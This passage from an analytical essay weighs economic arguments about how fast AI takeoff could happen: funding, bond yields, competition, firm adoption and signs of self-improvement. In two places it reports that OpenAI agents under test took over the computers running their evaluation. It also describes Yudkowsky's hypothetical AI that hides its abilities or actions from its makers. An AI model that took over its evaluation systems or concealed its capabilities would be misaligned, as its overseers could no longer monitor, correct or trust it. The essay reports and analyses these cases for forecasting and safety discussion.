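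In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop". On that reading, investors could know that they were paying for an attempt at it. He also notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which suggests that customers had covered most of its spending until then.

Investors' patience has limits. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October but only $1.1 to $1.3 trillion a month later. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares as investors began to doubt that data centres built with borrowed money would pay off soon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell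 its models, so some of their money returns to them. Amazon's investment can keep its data centres busy for a while when Anthropic spends it on compute, but it cannot replace spending by customers indefinitely.

Governments could fund the largest training runs if investors lost interest. The United States spent roughly $260 billion in today's money on the Apollo programme, which had no commercial customers. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power between states might think several times that amount well spent. The sceptic can reply that no government has yet paid for a leading model, and that a public project would take time to organise. The possibility of state funding is therefore a reason to doubt that the money must run out, but a poor basis for predicting a takeoff within a few years.

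### Models that work only for their makers

A company that used its best model only for its own research would not need customers for that model, though competition might make this approach unaffordable. The model would still have to do research more cheaply than people can, or the company would do better to hire more people.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In about two years, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two. Each 1 per cent speed-up had taken them roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

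METR then had several AI models work alone on the fastest version, with up to $10,000 each for running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, while the human effort in the whole project was worth about $250,000. So these agents were worth paying to make small improvements, but a company that gave them a large research budget would have wasted most of it.

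This is good evidence that companies could not have financed their research by replacing people with agents in the first half of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the end of the year. METR had not tested newer models such as Opus 5, its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the agents had no human colleagues. A person who knew when to use an agent ought to get more for the money than a person or an agent working alone, though METR's earlier experiments did not always show this.

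Better software could also make the runs cheaper. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that costs $10 billion to train now will cost $3.3 billion next year and $1.1 billion the year after. A company could then keep improving its models on a constant budget. But if its methods leak out, imitators get the same savings and can catch up sooner, so efficiency helps AI progress more than it helps the investor who paid for the original model.

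### What bond prices imply

Investors' beliefs about a takeoff should also affect the price of government bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People save so that they can spend more later, when they might be poorer. Someone who expects AI to make everybody far richer has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects AI to kill everybody. In both cases, people lend less and interest rates rise. In a standard economic model:

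real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × growth rate) + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. If impatience is 1 per cent and the dislike of uneven spending is 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent gives one of 21 per cent. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument in January 2023, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid about 1.5 per cent. They concluded that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within the next 30 years.

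They are probably right that investors did not confidently expect it, but investors could have thought it possible without a noticeable effect on bond prices. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing if AI has by then made everyone either immensely rich or dead. If investors give this a 10 per cent chance, the bond loses about 10 per cent of its value. Spread over 30 years, that raises its interest rate by only 0.35 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates. A 50 per cent chance would raise the rate by about 2.3 points.

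Critics also question the direction of the effect. A worker who expects AI to take her job in ten years has reason to save more now, and if many people do this, interest rates fall. Traders who see a takeoff coming may also be unable to move the price, because they could go bankrupt while they wait for the rest of the market to agree. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. According to the standard model, investors must have expected less growth than before, or thought both utopia and extinction less likely. That would be a strange reaction to better AI, so the model may be leaving something out.

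Bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026, but investors were also selling AI shares, so the rise is weak evidence that they had begun to believe in a takeoff. It matters to AI companies mainly because it makes borrowing more expensive. Each additional percentage point of interest on a $40 billion data centre costs $400 million a year.

Investors do not have to expect a takeoff to pay for one. People who bought Anthropic's shares may have hoped only for a very profitable software company, but its researchers can still spend the money on recursive self-improvement.

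### Slower growth or no takeoff

Suppose investors lose confidence, and spending on compute stops growing but does not fall. By Todd's estimate, the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30 per cent a year, so a constant budget would still buy about 1.4 times as much each year. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, the two together would improve about 4.3-fold a year, compared with about tenfold at recent rates. An advance that now takes a year would take about 19 months.

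The real slowdown might be greater, because the search for better software also needs compute. It would be greater still if spending collapsed and companies cancelled their orders. But the chips already in use would remain. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, new owners bought the bankrupt companies' cables cheaply and kept using them to carry data. Chips wear out and become outdated much sooner than cables, so a crash would leave the surviving companies with a few years of cheap compute at best.

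A shortage of money rules out a takeoff only if it arrives before AI can do most of the work of AI research. After that point, a company could try to improve its software on the chips it already has, and its success would depend on the returns to research and the need for experiments. The funding argument is therefore stronger the further away that point is. At its present rate of loss, OpenAI's $130 billion would last about three years, and Anthropic's reserves would last longer. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI systems will probably outperform the best human research teams in 2027, the companies already have the money to get there. If it takes until 2035, they will have to go back to investors several times, probably for larger amounts each time, and a few disappointing models like GPT-6.2 could end the funding.

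## Whether commercial competition makes progress gradual

Companies that depend on investors and customers have every reason to sell an improvement as soon as they have it. This is the basis of Paul Christiano's economic argument for gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having taken over the gradualist side of the debate from Robin Hanson, who expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains copied into computers. In simplified form, the argument that Christiano (2018) made in *Takeoff speeds* runs:

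1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. So before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a somewhat less capable one.
2. The less capable AI would already be enormously useful, and would speed up economic growth almost as much.
3. Many companies want the profits, so one of them will build and sell the weaker system as soon as it can.
4. The most powerful systems will therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed.

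Suppose that by 2032 some company could build an AI that does all of an accountant's work. If a rival can sell one in 2030 that does 80 per cent of it, each accountant has only a fifth of the work left to do per client and can serve five times as many clients. At 95 per cent, each can serve twenty times as many as before. The profession has therefore already changed greatly by the time the complete version arrives.

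Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because our brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built nuclear power stations. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI systems for exactly that, so usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still produced a small change to an ape's brain that opened up many fields at once, and AI researchers might find a similar change. The human case shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for any smaller step they can sell.

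### Missing ingredients, thresholds and secrets

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems come first but denied that they must have much effect. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may hardly work at all. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. It had come close an hour earlier, but a reactor that cannot quite sustain a chain reaction produces little power.

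The physics of reactors only partly supports him. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9 new ones, neutrons from an outside source multiply tenfold before they die out, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. At 0.99 they multiply a hundredfold, and above 1 the reaction grows by itself. Physicists could therefore see the threshold coming by counting neutrons, but not by waiting for electricity. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, the speed of AI research should give an earlier warning than sales.

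Yudkowsky also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. This example is weaker because it concerns how much one company gains from a market, while Christiano's argument is about the size of the whole market. One seller can take most of the business while total sales grow steadily for decades, as happened in online shopping.

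Some thresholds come from a system's surroundings. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its makers has good reason to behave well, while one that can hide everything is free to act. An AI that can drive a car makes no money until officials allow it on the road. Even the accountancy example has a threshold, because the number of accountants still limits how much work gets done when AI can do 95 per cent of the job, but not when it can do all of it.

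His last reply concerns secrecy. He imagined a company that has an AI redesign itself, gets an exciting result, gives the project ten times as much compute and decides not to tell outsiders. The AI then hides its abilities from the company. He offered this story only to show that Christiano's conclusion does not follow from its premises, and warned readers not to treat it as his forecast. A project that the world hardly notices is less plausible now that OpenAI has more than a billion users a week, but a famous company can still keep its best model secret.

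### What each view predicts about revenue

Christiano later quantified the disagreement. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. He took the fast view to allow anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales are now running at slightly over $100 billion a year, four steps above $10 million. Sales had a one-in-three chance of reaching this level before growth became explosive on the fast view, and were nearly certain to do so on the slow view. Someone who started with even odds should now give the slow view a probability of about 75 per cent.

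The obvious objection is that the fast view makes no prediction about AI too weak to set off an intelligence explosion. People were already using crude translation programs in the 1990s, and translation alone is a market of some $60 billion a year, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion, sales have passed two steps out of four, and the 75 per cent figure falls to 67. The test also favours the slow view, because every year of growing sales without an explosion counts as evidence for it, even if an explosion comes later.

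### Christiano in November 2026

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. In a lecture series, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he compared the risk of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

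Progress in mathematics is one of his main reasons. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had brought more advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but it also attracts far more investment.

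Christiano presents his change of mind as mainly about timing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying that he is happy with much of what he wrote, and that his most obvious mistake was to underestimate the speed of progress.

This gives the 2018 argument too much credit. The weaker systems did come first, and companies did rush to sell them. But if the two companies' combined sales kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third, they would reach about $500 billion a year after one year, $2.4 trillion after two and $11 trillion after three. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore arrive long before the tens of trillions of dollars that the slow view predicts. It might still take years to affect world output, but in that case the large economic effects would follow the most powerful systems instead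 of preceding them.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if companies have time to sell the weaker system, and customers have time to put it to use, before the stronger one appears. Suppose a rival is four months behind and automated research makes progress ten times as fast. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as once took more than three years. The rival still builds the weaker system, but hardly anyone has time to use it before it is obsolete. Competition therefore makes a takeoff gradual only if something else prevents AI research from speeding up that much.

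A sceptic can also use the 2018 argument against the 2026 forecast. If AI were within a year of beating people at almost everything, today's systems should already be good enough at most jobs for companies to pay trillions of dollars for them. This is a good reason to think that the forecast of one in three is too high. The argument is weaker, though, because firms don't quickly adopt whatever AI can do, and because an AI could become superb at research while remaining poor at other work.

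### Products or self-improvement

Other sceptics expect profit to steer companies away from self-improvement altogether. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They oppose a view they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both emphasise what AI could do for research.

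Erdil and Barnett give two main reasons. The first is that research and development has historically contributed only a small share of the growth in labour productivity. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post that summarises and criticises the essay, reports their figure as about 20 per cent. The second is that research is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning, researchers pursue goals over long periods, work with images and equipment, and keep track of a great deal of context. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total.

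The sceptics may well be right that most of AI's value lies outside research, but a takeoff does not require research to be the most valuable use. A company will automate its research if doing so pays, even if other uses of AI are worth ten times as much to the world. Research also makes money through the products it improves. Suppose a company with sales of $50 billion a year spends $5 billion on research that raises those sales by a fifth. The research brings in an extra $10 billion a year, most of which the accounts record as sales to ordinary businesses.

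OpenAI says it already saves money in this way. One of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped to improve the software that runs its models for customers and cut the cost of serving them by 20 per cent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. A company that spent $10 billion a year on serving customers would save $2 billion. Programming matters even more, because it is both Anthropic's most important market and a large part of AI research. A company that wants only to please its customers therefore still builds much of what an automated researcher needs. The profit motive would do much more to keep progress gradual if the best market for AI were less relevant to AI research, as customer service is.

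The companies also pursue self-improvement openly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher and is making strong progress towards having one by March 2028. OpenAI expects such a system to help with safety and to make advanced AI cheaper, which gives it a commercial reason to build one. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its investments in research, products and compute "are coming together", and that its large customer base gives every advance a direct route to market. On this account, the company can pursue both products and self-improvement, at least while it has enough chips for both.

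Erdil remains sceptical. He now works at Google DeepMind, and in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI will set off a self-sustaining explosion in software on a fixed stock of chips. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. They agreed that even the lower estimate is high enough to require a plan.

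### Unreleased models, shared chips and failed safety tests

Christiano's argument assumes that companies sell their best models, but the leading companies have better models than anyone can buy. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data from Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. This supports Yudkowsky's view, since a company's research could advance quickly while its customers notice little.

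The gap may exist because a company needs weeks or months to test a finished model and prepare it for sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same week that METR published its findings, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI #194*, so at least some of the three models may already have been in preparation for release. An unreleased model also earns nothing directly, which is expensive for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute on order. But even a constant delay widens the gap as research speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a model three months from release is as far ahead of public models as one six months from release used to be.

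Customers and researchers also need the same chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. If customers are waiting for those chips, OpenAI gives up roughly that much in sales.

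But sales also pay for more chips. A company might use half of its 100,000 chips to serve customers and earn enough to have 200,000 within a year. It could then do as much research with half its chips as a company that sold nothing and still had 100,000. After another year of growth at the same rate, it could do twice as much. Serving customers slows research at first but speeds it up later, unless the takeoff happens before the extra chips arrive.

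A company that expects a takeoff soon should therefore shift chips from customers to research. Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss such a shift in *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026). They also expect Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years, because those companies earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. According to the estimate from its IPO filing, Anthropic already devotes more than twice as much compute to training, research and internal use as to serving paying customers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that profit steers companies away from research.

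Safety failures can slow a company down. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI had planned that release for October, and released its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI sells about $4 billion worth of AI a month, so if a delay costs it a tenth of a month's sales, it loses $400 million, which is a strong incentive to fix problems early.

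However, a company that cannot sell a model may still be able to use it for research. The commercial penalty would slow sales more than self-improvement, and widen the gap between what the company has and what the public sees. The penalty protects better against a fast takeoff if the fault that prevents sales also makes the model a bad researcher. An agent that ignores its instructions needs supervision wherever it works, and people have limited time to supervise it.

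### Racing, and the proposals to slow down

Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry. Suppose two equal companies would each be worth $1 trillion if both slowed down. If only one slows down, $500 billion of its value moves to its rival. Each company that carries on at full speed adds a 5 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves both worthless. After allowing for that risk, one company's expected value is:

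| | Its rival slows down | Its rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | $1 trillion | $0.48 trillion |
| It carries on | $1.43 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on, and each ends up with $0.9 trillion instead of the $1 trillion it could have had if both had slowed down.

The result depends on how much a company loses by slowing down alone. If only $20 billion moved to the rival instead of $500 billion, each company would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much that rivals would catch up if the top companies paused. If he is right, those companies have more freedom to pause than they think. But a leading company may fear losing its position more than the financial loss would justify, and nobody knows how much a few months' lead would be worth during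 a takeoff.

In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies began saying publicly that they wanted to go slower. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an industry-wide slowdown on 6 September. OpenAI announced the same day that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Six days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

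Anthropic committed to evaluators, which do not by themselves put a company behind its rivals, but left the measure that would slow it down to an agreement with others. We would expect this if the pressure to race is real and the people who run the companies dislike it. There is reason to be a little suspicious, though, because a leading company also benefits when its rivals slow down, and it risks little by calling for an agreement that may never come.

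Companies do sometimes pause alone. OpenAI stopped some of its training after a serious failure of its own, in which agents it was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation, but only while it improved its security, testing and monitoring. A longer pause would need some way for rivals to check on each other. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of each company's base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steep fall would show that a company was moving quickly. By then Amodei had also published a second essay, on what AI legislation should include. A law could remove the penalty for slowing down alone, at least among companies in the same country.

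Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that if a foreign government stole a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the company could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own AI going wrong. Companies could keep selling their existing models during such a pause, so it would cost them less than a complete halt.

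If Anthropic and OpenAI end up with most of the world's AI compute, a slowdown will be easier to arrange, because two companies can agree more easily than ten. But Christiano's original argument will be less reliable, because it needs many rivals with enough chips to build the weaker system and sell it first.

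## How quickly the rest of the economy takes AI up

However many companies sell a powerful AI system, it changes the economy only as their customers put it to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades. They set out their view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. They mean that it will reach the world in the same stages as electricity. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, illustrated the stages with software engineering:

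| Stage | In software by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Methods: researchers give models new abilities | Models were improving rapidly |
| Products: companies turn those abilities into something usable | Companies were selling coding agents |
| Early adoption: people learn to use the products | Programmers had moved from casual experiments to more careful methods |
| Adaptation: organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology | Hardly anything had happened yet |

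Narayanan expects the last stage to be the slowest, as it was with electricity, which factories took 40 years to adapt to. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the gears and belts that carried power around the building, which did not work well. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, under new labour laws.

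In a September 2025 newsletter guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing a product's release with its use. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which shows that some barriers to use can fall quickly.

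### Self-improvement as an exception

Narayanan told his audience that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. The 2025 guide concedes in a footnote that he and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. But he also argued in Seoul that self-improvement in a laboratory would not suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguishes four achievements, none of which guarantees any of the others: recursive self-improvement, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory.

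These claims are consistent only if self-improving AI would leave most of the obstacles in place, and whether it would depends on the obstacle. Narayanan lists reliability as one. If an agent that scores 70 per cent on a test succeeds every time at the same 70 per cent of tasks, a firm can safely hand those tasks over. But if it fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, somebody has to check everything it does. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He counts reliability among the problems that laboratories will not solve, but it is partly a property of the model, so automated researchers might well improve it. Those researchers could do much less about a law that forbids a hospital to use the model.

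### Weak links

Economists reach a similar conclusion with an argument much like Amdahl's law, in which the slow steps, or weak links, limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, five to inspect the damage and five to do the paperwork. If AI does all the paperwork for free but the inspection takes as long as before, the same staff can handle only twice as many claims.

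Luis Garicano says in an interview with Persuasion that AI can invent any number of promising cancer drugs, but each must still go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. He is right about the delay, but better compounds would make the trials more productive. If one candidate in ten now passes and AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if no drug arrived sooner.

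*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole American economy on this idea. Charles Jones, who devised the growth model behind the estimates of r, and Christopher Tonetti divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Every task is essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. The economy grew mainly because firms kept moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

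They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite in about 2060. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that people still do.

Even the second simulation is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, puts growth in his fastest scenario at 13 per cent a year by 2040. If growth follows a simple curve from that rate to infinity in 2060, output doubles over four years in the 2040s but does not double within a single year until about 2056.

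The forecast depends heavily on how fast machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. To find out which tasks firms had automated in the past, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they describe as "heroic". Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

In the insurance example, the same staff can produce twice as much each time AI halves the work that only people can do. Output grows by about 15 per cent a year if that work halves every five years, and by about 32 per cent if it halves every two and a half. Jones's fastest scenario and Bayesian Investor's forecast therefore differ by only about a factor of two in how quickly the weak links disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of the economic literature, describes another model in which growth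 can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to weak links, but much of it may be about the pace of automation.

The time AI saves on a job depends on the order of the steps it can do as well as their number. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study jobs in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, AI can do five of them instantly, and a person needs half an hour to check the AI's work before taking over. If the five steps come one after another, one check is enough and the job takes five and a half hours. If they alternate with human steps, the job needs five checks and takes seven and a half hours. A firm may therefore give AI a step that people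 do better, just to avoid a handover. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that in existing automation AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Gains from AI can thus stay small while there are gaps between the steps it can do, and then grow quickly as those gaps close.

### What firms reported

The US Census Bureau, which has the most representative sample of American firms, asked them whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025 only about 11 per cent had, weighted by employment, which was one percentage point lower than shortly before, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Some economists think the question was too narrow, because a manager whose staff use AI only for emails might answer no. On a broader question, the share of firms using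 AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031.

Other surveys find far more use but little effect:

| Who answered | Use of AI | Effect or depth of use |
|---|---|---|
| Executives of about 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% use it | 89% saw no effect on productivity over three years |
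| Companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey | 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, against 27% a year earlier | 37% report any effect on profits, the same as a year earlier |
| 2,473 American small-business owners, August 2026 | 86% use it | 15% have fully built it into their main operations |

The first survey comes from economists in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and the 89 per cent figure comes from @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey. Klement's *High hopes* (2026) reports that the executives put the average productivity gain at about 0.3 per cent over three years and expected 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives know their firms' results, but they used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week, so they may be poor judges of what it could do. The small-business owners had all been through a Goldman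 Sachs training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), and probably take up new tools more readily than most. Few of them had reorganised their main operations around AI, and the share is probably lower still among other small businesses.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. This fits Narayanan's estimate that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If coding and debugging went 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, engineers would finish about 27 per cent more projects. This is close to 30 per cent partly by luck, because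 the study measured how much coding people did, not how fast they did it, and 180 per cent is the top of a range. The study is still good evidence that a large gain in one step can lead to a much smaller gain in finished software. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another limit, since people have only so much time to try new programs.

Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, as he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. This is weaker evidence than the release figures, because total pay rises only if customers want enough extra software. Employment figures can be misleading for the same reason. Narayanan says that AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. One reason he gives is that there is almost no limit to what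 people could translate.

### Planning cycles, laboratories and attackers

A reader of Hanson's post replied that it was too early to look for effects on pay. Many software engineers had seen for only about a year that agents would change their work, the reader said, and the quicker executives had been trying to adapt for perhaps half that time. None of them had yet completed an annual review or a hiring plan with capable agents available. This is a strong reply to the claim that the surveys prove AI has little economic value. The survey of executives, for instance, ended in January 2026 and asked mostly about years when agents were much weaker. The reply is weaker support for a fast economic takeoff, because a firm that needs a year to draw up its first plan will need several more to carry it out.

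The same reader observed that start-ups and AI companies do not wait for annual plans. AI companies may well find AI the easiest to adopt, because their staff understand the technology, their work is already on computers, and they can change a model that does not suit them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its employees wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short passages from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. Anthropic changed how it worked twice in a few years, while factories took decades to adapt to electricity. Although this is a company's account of its own success, it is enough to show that national averages are a poor guide to adoption inside AI laboratories.

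Security threats may also arise before AI is widely adopted. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. A bank needs all its essential systems to work, while a thief needs only one of them to fail. If a bank has 100 systems and an AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking into each, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Defenders can use AI too, but a hospital with old software has to test and install every repair, and attackers can strike in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks, like benefits, arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The OpenAI agents that took over the computers running their evaluation are a counterexample, because this happened during testing.

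### Many small jumps at once

Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think. In his November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, he notes that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an explosion, although it took only about three years. If AI keeps improving at its present steady pace, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. People living through that might not be able to tell it from an explosion.

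Smith is right that steady progress could have equally dramatic results. But the dispute about takeoff is over how long that would take. In his examples, halving the pace of progress delays an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he calls the difference "small potatoes". But a delay from 2032 to 2037 would nearly double the time a government has to rewrite its laws or a hospital has to secure its computers.

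Smith's more original argument is that smoothly improving AI may not produce smooth economic growth, because firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that use then rises very quickly but soon stops rising. He cites research that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines.

This can be reconciled with Narayanan's 40 years if the technology became useful to different industries at different times. Suppose every industry doubles its output within two years of that point. If industries reach it evenly over 40 years, the economy grows by an average of about 1.7 per cent a year. If rapidly improving AI brings them all to that point within five years, it grows by about 15 per cent a year. Past technologies may therefore have spread slowly partly because they improved slowly. A sceptic who relies on the history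 of electricity has to show that customers were the main cause of the delay and would still be if the technology improved much faster.

Clinical trials, construction and legislation would still take time, so an economic takeoff within months remains very unlikely. A takeoff in capability is less constrained, because AI companies can train their next models without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Slow adoption affects these companies only by limiting what they need from outside, such as revenue, chips, electricity and practice for their models at real jobs. Over five or ten years, a shortage of these could hold AI research back considerably, but a software takeoff lasting a year could run mostly on the money and chips that the companies already have.

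## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

A software takeoff of that kind would first show in how fast AI companies improve their models. The title of Ramez Naam's essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expresses the sceptics' doubt. Progress can speed up for many reasons, such as a new training method or a bigger budget, so to tell whether a takeoff has begun, one has to know both whether AI progress is accelerating and how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself.

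### The public record

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, predicted four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to early results only, checked the curve's predictions against scores from the following six months, then added another result and repeated the process.

Progress on three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

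So AI progress has accelerated, at least in mathematics and programming. But the timing fits a moderate sceptic's view, because the change came in 2024, when AI was still of little help to researchers. Progress sped up because people had found a better way to train models. Epoch AI cannot rule out a more gradual acceleration, because several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted the scores almost as well.

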